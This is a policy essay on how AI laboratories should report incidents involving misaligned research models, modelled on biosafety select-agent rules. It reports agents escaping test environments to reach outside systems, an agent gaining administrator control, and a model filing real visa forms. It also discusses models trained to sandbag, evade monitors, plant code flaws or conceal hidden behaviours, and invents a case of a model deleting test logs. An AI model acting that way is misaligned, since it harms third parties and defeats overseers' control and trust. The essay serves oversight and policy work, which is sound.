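Meta also disclosed that its agents had got out of a test and reached an outside organization's systems, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. Cross dates the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to July and August. For Anthropic, at least, those are the months of disclosure, and the events began much earlier.

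The same article describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. In the institute's own tests, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). A rate that high suggests that developers who have found only a few such cases may not have looked closely enough, although the study's tasks may have invited this behavior more than ordinary work does.

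In October, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, which involved an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and took place during an evaluation of a model's alignment. No private data was accessed. The target published the account itself, as Hugging Face had done in July. After three months of publicity, tests were still reaching other people's systems.

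In the incident that most resembles a theft, a handful of people outside Anthropic gained access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had given only to selected companies. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), they got in through a system linked to a contractor and had reportedly been using the model since its launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, since the owner can cut off the users. But if outsiders had gained access to a misaligned research model in the same way, the public might also have learned of it first from the press.

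### How typical the delays were

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Three of the four incidents in the table took longer to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack after 10 days.

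The true median time from incident to disclosure is probably longer than 70 days. Manifold could count only incidents disclosed by October 30, so a September break-in that a developer announces next spring would be missing. The figure also combines the time before discovery and the time from discovery to disclosure, so it cannot show whether companies are slow to notice incidents or slow to report them.

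The disclosures also often lacked detail. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. A developer needs both to know whether its own tests are vulnerable to the same failure. Manifold sells security products and has an interest in showing that disclosure is poor, but anyone can check these two figures against the published reports.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

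On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the incidents around it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. If both numbers are right and cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the cases it knew about.

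OpenAI did not necessarily hide the other two-thirds from their victims. Some may have stayed inside the company's own network, and others may have been waiting on the Slow Track. The state also says that OpenAI gave it redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, so the company had told some people about incidents without telling the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's statement makes this less clear by calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

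Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knows of. Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, disputed this. He said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic's disclosures support his claim that the problem is common, but they do not show whether OpenAI withheld information.

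The complaint also describes an incident on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had become much faster since May, but stopping a run still depended on someone being available to make the decision.

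A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI says the model was only for internal use.

California is suing OpenAI under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering others with unsafe tests. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation and a court order to fix the problem. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. Even if the state wins on every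 claim, the case probably won't settle how soon a developer must report an incident, because it is mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

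## What should a reporting duty for misaligned research models cover?

A reporting duty for misaligned research models should cover five kinds of events: unauthorized copying, copies the laboratory cannot account for, access outside the approved environment, transfers without permission or under the wrong label, and behavior the experiment was not designed to produce. The duty should apply to the model's weights, training data and recipes that would let someone rebuild the model, and other models made from it. Deadlines should depend mainly on how capable the model is and whether it has left the organization.

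None of the current laws or main proposals covers all five events. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies themselves decide how, when and what to report.

### Theft, loss and release of something easy to copy

The three events in the select agent rule have rough equivalents for a research model. The last two rows of the table describe events the rule leaves out.

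| Select agent rule | Equivalent for a research model | How a laboratory might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone copies the model without permission | Access logs and network records |
| Loss | The laboratory cannot say who holds a copy | Checking a register of copies against what is actually stored |
| Release | The model runs, or acts, outside the environment approved for it | Network monitoring, or a complaint from an outsider |
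| None | The model goes to someone not approved to have it, or goes out under the wrong label | Comparing the file with the register |
| None | The model does something the written plan did not predict | Comparing results with the plan |

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the evidence of a theft will usually be indirect, such as a large overnight file transfer or a login from a former employee's account. If laboratories had to report a theft only after proving that a copy existed, they might never have to report it.

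The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, covers attempted thefts that the developer thinks had a credible prospect of success. It also covers a model's attempts to copy its own weights out, an obvious worry with a model trained to escape control.

The duty should also cover unauthorized copying that isn't malicious. A researcher who is allowed to use a model but not copy it might put it on a laptop to work from home, and the laptop lacks the protections of the company's network.

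Loss needs the most adjustment, because a loss of control over weights will often show up as an extra copy, not as something missing, like a vial of anthrax. Suppose a laboratory's register lists three copies of a model: one on its research computers, one in backup storage and one at an outside testing firm. The firm's contract ended in March, and in June nobody can confirm that the firm deleted its copy. No copy is missing, but the laboratory doesn't know who holds the model. A check might also turn up a fourth copy that the backup system made automatically.

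A reporting duty requires a register of every copy of a model, where it is and who can use it. A laboratory that has never listed its copies cannot tell when one is missing, just as nobody could report the loss of the forgotten smallpox vials. Most discrepancies will probably be clerical errors, as they are with select agents.

The nearest equivalent of the "primary barriers" around a pathogen is an approved environment, which consists of the computers, network connections and people that the laboratory has approved in writing for a model before anyone runs it. A release happens if an unapproved person uses the model, someone runs it on an unapproved computer, or the model acts on something outside the environment while still running inside it.

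An ordinary Anthropic model provided an example of the last. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), testers asked it to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model ran on the right computers the whole time, but the live website was not part of the test, so under this definition Anthropic would have had to report a release.

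### Transfers and wrong labels

The CDC's H5N1 shipment did not look like a release because the virus stayed in suitable laboratories. A reporting duty for research models should explicitly cover this kind of event. It would apply when someone sends a model to anyone the register does not list as approved, or sends it to an approved person under a label that hides what it is.

Labels matter a great deal for models because a research model is hard to tell from the ordinary model it came from. The two are usually files of about the same size that run on the same software and answer most questions alike. Asking the model may not reveal which one it is. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors for testing detection methods, and trained them not to confess. Their instructions for writing the training answers favor a bland reply or a change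 of subject over any hint of the hidden behavior. Someone who received such a model without its label could use it for a long time before suspecting anything.

Checking a model file is much easier than checking a vial. A computer can calculate the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the register in minutes. Converting or compressing a model also changes its fingerprint, so staff would have to register each new version as they made it.

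*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports give the exact version of the model and system involved, and that developers log the training data and methods behind each new version. The recommendations are meant for investigating harmful incidents, but the same records would show whether a model was labeled correctly.

### Behavior the experiment was not designed to produce

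The select agent rule does not require labs to report unexpected results. The case for requiring it is stronger for research models, because an unexpected result in one may reveal something about the models that other developers sell.

Emergent misalignment is the obvious example of a surprise worth reporting. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey, conducted before the finding became public, in which experts found it highly unexpected. If experts did not foresee it, a single laboratory is poorly placed to decide alone which surprises other developers need to hear about.

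The duty would therefore require researchers to write a plan before training that records the disposition they want to instill, the tests they will run and the behavior they expect. For the insecure-code model, one paragraph would have been enough, stating that the model should write code with security flaws and that its answers to other questions should not change. The model's first threat against humans would then have contradicted the plan.

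Existing wording fits research models badly. Moran's bill requires a report when a model shows signs of trying to deceive its evaluators or escape oversight. It exempts behavior that comes "solely" from an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what would happen in deployment. But a research model's bad behavior comes from its training as well as the evaluation, and researchers build it to learn how deployed models might behave. A strict reading could therefore require reports of successful experiments, while a loose reading would exempt anything a research model did in a test, because nobody intends to deploy it.

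In October 2026 three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices that take another approach. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If someone deliberately gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, the resulting actions count as instructed.

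This sensibly keeps successful experiments out of the definition. However, if a backdoored research model broke into another company's server, the harm to that company would be the same whether or not someone had trained the model to do it. The written plan should therefore determine what is reportable only while the model's effects stay inside the approved environment. The laboratory should report any effects outside it, expected or not.

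### Weights, data and recipes

The reporting duty should cover the files needed to make a research model as well as its finished weights, because someone who steals those files may be able to make the model themselves.

Researchers often store a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to an existing model. Moran's bill defines weights as internal artifacts "sufficient to reproduce" a model or make it usable. An adapter doesn't work without the existing model, so a company could argue that it falls outside the definition. But if the existing model is public, anyone who steals the adapter can reproduce the fine-tuned model.

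The same goes for training data and the recipe (the settings and steps the researchers used). The forum post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* says that fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than building a model from scratch, so a thief who has both could afford to repeat the work. The select agent regulations similarly cover nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if no virus is present.

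The duty should cover only files and instructions detailed enough to rebuild a particular model. If it also covered general methods, every paper about misalignment could count as an incident.

A model made from a misaligned research model should also count as misaligned until tests show that the harmful disposition is gone. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some deceptive behaviors survived ordinary safety training, so a developer who has tried to train a behavior away cannot assume success. CDC scientists made a similar assumption in 2014, when they believed their anthrax samples had been inactivated. The duty should also cover a model that became misaligned by accident, from the time its developers recognize the misalignment.

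### Models that researchers publish on purpose

Nobody appears to count how many misaligned research models are public, but researchers publish them regularly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues put their fine-tuned models, training data and code online in 2025 so that others could study emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes tests on nine publicly downloadable models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every model became misaligned with every set of training data. The AuditBench researchers released their models in 2026.

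Researchers will likely publish more misaligned models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites AuditBench and several other recent projects that built or studied such models, including models that deliberately underperform on tests. Publishing them is scientifically useful because other researchers can check a result or compare detection methods only if they have the same model.

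These models add to a much larger public supply of unsafe ones. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Those models will answer dangerous requests but generally have no hidden disposition.

A pathogen release is bad by definition, but the release of a misaligned research model could be either an incident or a routine publication, depending only on whether somebody approved it. The duty should therefore exempt a model that its makers chose to publish, provided they recorded the decision beforehand. Otherwise, a laboratory that leaked a model could avoid reporting it by claiming that it had meant to publish all along.

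Reporting a later theft also has little point once a model is published, because the thief could have downloaded it. Anyone who publishes a research model should still state on the download page what it was trained to do, and should report the omission if that statement is missing. People who copy the model elsewhere may drop the statement, and no reporting duty on the original laboratory can prevent that.

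### How far published proposals go

Most proposals base the duty to report on harm. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes mandatory reporting of incidents, in which an AI system causes harm, and near misses, in which chance or a timely intervention prevents harm. Its example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other cars are there. Reporting would be voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

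If testers received a mislabeled code-sabotaging model and caught a flaw before using the code, CSET's approach would require a report of this near miss. Theft of the model's weights would probably count as a hazard, because the AI system did not carry out the theft and no harm has nearly occurred yet. The laboratory would then not have to report the theft, even though it is the more dangerous event.

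Two bills in Congress avoid this by making the theft itself reportable. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists three triggers that apply even if no harm has occurred: unauthorized access to weights, a model's loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline is 72 hours. Moran's bill allows seven days but requires faster reports if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

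| Proposal | Stolen weights, no harm yet | Wrong label, caught in time | Unexpected deception in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Probably voluntary | Mandatory if harm nearly occurred | Mandatory if harm occurred or nearly occurred |
| *AI Incident Reporting Act* | Mandatory | Mandatory only if serious harm was likely and luck prevented it | Mandatory unless the exemption for evaluations applies |
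| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory | Probably not covered | Mandatory if the test was not designed to elicit it |
| NIST and other agencies (voluntary) | A cybersecurity incident, not a control incident | Not covered unless the agent then acts without instruction | Covered if significant and uninstructed |

The bills also differ in whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so most university groups would be exempt. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department set the threshold, and would cover anyone who fine-tunes a model past it. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can engage in reportable behavior, which includes deceiving evaluators, as small models trained to deceive can. But it would also have to find that such models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, which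 would probably exclude most of these small models.

Other proposals cover near misses or the contents of a report in more detail. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) treat the scope of mandatory reporting as unsettled, because wider coverage may reveal emerging risks but burdens the people who file reports and the authorities who read them. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who would make reporting mandatory only for high-consequence events and voluntary for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it offers little guidance on theft.

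*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives a preliminary list of what a report on a security incident involving AI agents should contain, based on consultations with 23 experts. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive information and that attackers might target the reporting process. These risks are especially serious for misaligned research models, because a full account of how a model behaves and what triggers the behavior could help someone misuse it. The first notice should therefore describe the danger but omit details that would help someone reproduce it.

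Governments are also moving toward wider coverage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack had not met the state's reporting threshold. Australia has accepted a review's recommendation to consider mandatory reporting, which could include improper model behavior as well as cyber incidents, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. None of these rules or proposals would necessarily cover a person who mislabels a model.

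### A graded scheme of deadlines

A single deadline for all five events would be too slow for a stolen frontier model or needlessly fast for a misfiled small one. The illustrative scheme below instead sets deadlines according to how far the model or its effects have spread and whether the model is more capable than those anyone can already download. A laboratory can usually establish both facts quickly.

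| What has happened | No more capable than public models | More capable than public models |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned behavior, confined to the approved environment | Quarterly summary | 15 days |
| Model or its effects outside the approved environment, but inside the organization | Quarterly summary | 72 hours |
| A copy is, or may be, outside the organization without permission | 15 days | 24 hours |
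| Model has affected an outsider's systems | 72 hours, and tell the outsider the same day | 24 hours, and tell the outsider the same day |

The deadlines apply to a short notice to a government office. A fuller account would follow within seven days, as with Form 3. Most of the periods come from existing state laws. The quarterly summary resembles a New York requirement that the largest developers summarize, every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A laboratory with nothing to report would not need to send a summary.

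The reporting period should start as it does in New York, where, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. Under that rule, waiting for a meeting of everyone involved would not have extended the deadline for the H5N1 report.

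The four cases below are invented.

In the first case, a company trains a copy of its best unreleased model to plant subtle flaws in code. An engineer saves it under the ordinary model's name, and the team that reviews the company's own software uses it for nine days before a fingerprint check reveals the mistake. The model has left its approved environment but not the company. The company should tell the review team on day 9 and has until day 12 to notify the authority. If it finds on day 10 that some of the reviewed code has gone to customers and contains planted flaws, it must tell those customers that day and the authority by day 11. A duty based only on the type of event would treat both situations alike, because the original mix-up is the same.

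In the second case, a graduate student fine-tunes a 0.5-billion-parameter public model to give bad medical advice, then uploads it to a public site with the wrong privacy setting. Forty people download it before anyone notices. The university has 15 days to report. It could have published the model on purpose without reporting anything, so the leak adds little danger by itself, but the people who downloaded it may not know what it is. The student should therefore replace the page with a warning instead of deleting it, because it is the one place where those people might look for an explanation.

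In the third case, an intruder gets into a developer's network and opens a folder containing a frontier model trained to evade monitoring. Network records show a large outgoing transfer, but staff cannot tell whether it finished. The 24 hours start at once, because a copy may have left the network. The authority cannot get the weights back, but it can warn other developers about the intruder's methods and ask cloud companies to watch for someone running a model of that size. The developer can tell security teams what the model's evasion looks like.

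The fourth case is unplanned deception. A developer trains a capable model to score badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills. The developer predicts the low scores in its written plan, but the model also deletes entries from the test log. Nothing outside the test is affected, so the developer has 15 days to report. If the model were small, the developer would include the event in its quarterly summary instead. The plan would also make it harder to claim California's exemption for evaluations, because it didn't mention deleting records. If the model had deleted the company's real security logs, it would have acted outside the approved environment, and the deadline would be 72 hours.

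The weakest part of the scheme is the comparison with public models. Capability has no single measure, and a company facing a 24-hour deadline would have a reason to call its model ordinary. The company should therefore classify the model in the register on the day it is made, before there is anything to report. It would also need to review the classification regularly, because a model that is exceptional this year may be no more capable next year than one anyone can download for free.

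### Objections to covering so much

Critics can fairly say that most misaligned research models are too weak to do much harm. The published ones generally start from models that anyone can download, and a criminal would get more help from an advanced model stripped of its safeguards. This is why the scheme requires so little in its left-hand column. But it doesn't justify exempting research models altogether, because laboratories also experiment on their strongest models, and a weak model can still do damage if people trust it. For example, a small code-writing model that plants security flaws can do harm if a user mistakes it for an ordinary one.

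A second objection is that reports of expected misbehavior would flood the system. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a monitoring system that reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. The most common kinds of misbehavior, such as getting around restrictions, each appeared in less than 1% of traffic, but a kind that appeared in only 0.1% of 20 million runs would still produce 20,000 cases. Research models misbehave far more often than these ordinary agents because researchers train them to.

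The written plan would exclude most of this, since predicted behavior inside the approved environment is not reportable. Repeated events with the same cause could go into a single report that states how many there were. Whether to count repeats as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so a regulator would have to choose a rule. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for ways to filter out spurious reports, which will matter more if AI agents begin to file them.

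However, a 2026 OpenAI incident showed a serious weakness in exempting expected behavior. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company regarded this as a kind of misalignment it had already documented, and did not disclose it. Outside researchers reconstructed the posts and published the story. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident did not fit neatly into either the security-breach or the serious-harm category of the EU's code.

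A behavior should therefore count as "expected" only if the plan for that particular model predicted it, even if the developer has seen it before in other models. Any effect on an outsider should be reported even if the plan predicted it, because the outsider had no part in the prediction. Under the graded scheme, OpenAI would have had to tell the wiki's owner the same day.

The objection about cost has the best evidence. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports that skeptics warn broad mandates could raise compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. This would be harder on a university group of three researchers than on a large company, and some groups might drop the work or avoid describing their models as misaligned.

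The select agent system gives some idea of the size of the effect. A 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared anthrax and Ebola research before and after the 2002 rules. It found that the field had grown, with more papers and more authors, so regulation had not driven scientists away overall. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money as before. Government spending on biodefense rose sharply in the same years, which probably explains the growth and may explain part of the higher cost.

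Reporting is a small part of the burden of the select agent rules, which also require security checks, registration, inspections and special rooms. A duty for research models would need a register, a one-page plan for each experiment and occasional notices. For a group that works only with small public models, that might take a few hours a month, though nobody has measured it. Large developers would spend more time on it because they make many more models, but they already need to know where their weights are.

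If a reporting duty exempts published models but not private ones, a group might publish a model mainly to avoid the modest burden of keeping a register of copies. Requiring researchers to record their decision before publishing would discourage this only if someone else had to approve the publication. Universities have committees that review biological experiments, but few have one that would know what to ask about a deceptive language model.

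## What would make AI laboratories honor such a duty?

AI laboratories are more likely to honor a reporting duty if hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it. Reports of serious incidents should therefore go to a regulator that runs no AI experiments, and reports of near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. Outsiders also need enough access to find incidents a laboratory has not reported. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and other older industries, since no AI developer has yet had to report this much.

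### A legal duty or voluntary reports

Voluntary reporting can bring in events that no law would cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim), which compares nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A voluntary system can also start before lawmakers agree on definitions. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for a voluntary system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The 2026 disclosures give some support to voluntary reporting, because probably no law compelled them and OpenAI's prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

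American railroads offer a less encouraging example. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's voluntary system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's success would carry over to AI. AI developers compete fiercely, guard their technical details, and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

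Legal duties have a better record of producing reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also describe a 2023 study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average.

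The same study shows how a loophole can weaken such a duty. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw about 13% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that covered complete weights but not adapters would encourage laboratories to avoid reporting in the same way.

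The European Union's aviation rules combine a legal duty to report with a voluntary channel, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*. The rules also require officials to remove identifying details and protect people who report honest mistakes. A similar system for misaligned research models would make it compulsory to report thefts, losses, releases, wrong transfers and unplanned behavior. The voluntary channel would take reports of events such as a mislabeled model that a colleague noticed before anyone sent it.

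### Who should receive the reports

The two channels probably need different recipients. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run compulsory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers usually run those meant for learning. Few systems do both well, since people who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Regulators also may not try very hard to collect reports, because a large number of them can make their supervision look poor.

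An AI safety institute would understand a report about a deceptive model better than an emergency office such as Cal OES would. But an institute that relies on companies for voluntary access to their models has a reason not to upset them, so it would be more useful as an adviser to the regulator than as the only recipient of reports.

An industry forum could warn other developers fastest. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that sharing information about risks would help developers improve their safety practices and emergency plans. But a forum of large companies would leave out universities, and its members would share an interest in keeping embarrassing incidents private. The regulator should therefore send warnings to the forum rather than rely on it to pass incidents on.

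Requiring reports to too many authorities would create duplicate work. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate others. An AI developer could soon have to report one event to California, New York and the European Commission. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would add the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

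The Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler model. It takes a single report of an event such as a chemical spill or railroad accident and passes it to the right agencies. A similar contact point for AI, staffed around the clock, would have passed on OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in much sooner.

### When the recipient runs its own laboratories

The CDC and APHIS both have laboratories that fall under the program they run, so they show what can go wrong when the recipient of incident reports also does the work it oversees.

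GAO's 2017 report *High-Containment Laboratories* found signs that the government treated its own laboratories more gently. From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. Neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory. The health department's Inspector General had decided against such fines, reasoning that the government would only be paying itself and that corrective action plans work better. The program referred several laboratories to the Inspector General for failing to kill a pathogen completely, but it did not refer the health department's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014.

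These figures don't prove favoritism, since GAO did not compare how often federal and other laboratories committed serious violations. The program adopted written criteria for referrals in 2017, after GAO asked for them. But an outsider could not tell leniency from a fair decision, and a private laboratory that expects unequal treatment has less reason to be open.

The two agencies tried to solve the problem by inspecting each other. In March 2015 they amended their 2012 agreement so that the CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories. APHIS still led at least three of these inspections later that year, including one at an APHIS laboratory. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also kept helping to inspect CDC laboratories, because APHIS lacked their expertise in human disease.

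The program's defenders have a reasonable case for keeping it where it is. Its inspectors can consult government scientists, and the CDC's emergency staff helped it respond quickly when the Dugway anthrax shipments came to light in 2015. A country can separate the two roles, as Great Britain does by giving the same job to an independent health and safety agency, but it must then find the expertise elsewhere.

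Several possible recipients of AI reports would have similar conflicts:

- The UK AI Security Institute runs risky experiments itself. If it received Britain's reports, it would have to report its own agents' unauthorized actions on the internet to itself.
- The US Commerce Department, the recipient in one draft federal bill, has an office that tests AI models. The department also promotes American industry.
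- The Defense Department buys AI from the companies that would report to it under S. 5601, and it might hesitate to suspend a supplier it depends on.
- An industry-run regulator would answer partly to the companies it oversees. The Trump administration has considered a body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves, according to Lau and colleagues.
- Evaluation firms have incidents too, such as the probing of Epoch AI's website.

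Cal OES and the New York office lack expertise, but they do not appear to run AI experiments, which is a point in their favor. If lawmakers choose a body that does run them, the law itself should name another recipient for that body's own reports, because an agreement between agencies is too easy to overlook, as APHIS showed.

### Who files and what becomes public

The company should bear the legal duty, because it holds the logs and the register of copies. But employees should also be able to report directly, because a second account of an AI incident would let the regulator check the company's version. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that the FAA's systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

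An employee who reports an incident should be able to keep their name from the employer. The regulator could know the name and promise not to disclose it, because follow-up questions are difficult or impossible if the regulator doesn't know who reported. The company's own report cannot be anonymous, because the regulator must know whom to contact about a stolen model.

Publishing incident reports is harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to underreporting. The paper suggests replacing narrative accounts with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. That works for thousands of incidents, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Either readers would guess which company was involved, or the categories would be too broad to teach anyone much.

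For large developers, it would be more honest to publish the company's name, the type of event and the cause once the immediate danger has passed. Employees' names, training recipes and the triggers for a model's hidden behavior should stay confidential. Universities and small firms are more numerous, so grouped figures would usually be enough for them.

Annual totals should include the number of research models the laboratories had registered as well as the number of incidents they reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that without separate estimates of use and harm, a more widely used system can look more harmful. The recipient should also publish what it did with the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes published records of how officials received or handled specific incidents among its criteria for judging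 governments, which is a good test because a portal can exist for years without anyone using it.

Laboratories also learn from talking to each other. The Federal Select Agent Program helped set up an online forum for registered laboratories in 2016, and laboratory representatives told GAO it was very helpful. Some had never before had a chance to exchange experiences with people who did the same job at other laboratories.

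### What should follow a report

A report should lead quickly to a warning for anyone at risk and then to a correction, but not automatically to a fine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection or regulatory credit to companies that disclose near misses. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for use in court.

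Such protection needs limits. It could keep the report itself out of a lawsuit while leaving victims free to prove the same facts from other records. If it shielded the facts too, a company could report a break-in mainly to avoid paying damages. The protection should not apply to a company that knowingly hid an incident or repeatedly failed to fix the cause.

The prospect of a lawsuit can also lead companies to document less, according to Wei and Heim. California's suit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own account of events, so other companies' lawyers may advise them to write less down. A legal requirement to keep a register, access logs and a written plan for each experiment would make that advice harder to follow.

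An independent body should also investigate serious incidents. Otherwise, the main evidence about a stolen deceptive model would be the company's own account, as it was for OpenAI's delays in 2026. CSET recommends an investigative safety board for AI. Aviation already has one, the National Transportation Safety Board, which finds causes but has no power to regulate or punish. Wei and Heim credit this separation with making companies more willing to cooperate.

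### Finding the incidents nobody reports

If a laboratory doesn't report an incident, others may still discover it. The table gives a rough judgment of how likely this is for each of the five events.

| Event | Access logs and audits | Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Often, if somebody reads the logs | Only with access to security records | Not until the thief uses the model | Security staff may know |
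| The laboratory loses track of a copy | Yes, by comparing the register with storage | If they can search storage | No | Sometimes |
| A model goes out under the wrong label | Yes, from its fingerprint | If they check transfers | The recipient, perhaps much later | The sender, on noticing |
| The model does something unplanned | Only if transcripts and the plan survive | Yes, with the same records | No | The researchers |
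| The model acts outside its approved environment | Yes, if logs cover the network | Yes, if they review those runs | Only if the victim notices | Sometimes |

Access logs are the best way to detect copying of a model's files, because an inventory of the originals doesn't reveal copies. Experts told GAO that checking vials does little to prevent theft of pathogens, since someone could remove part of a sample and grow more without changing the inventory. A log can at least record who opened a model's files. But Anthropic's logs contained evidence of its models' break-ins for months before the company looked. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of one of the company's systems, so a laboratory should keep a copy of its logs where neither its staff nor its models can change them.

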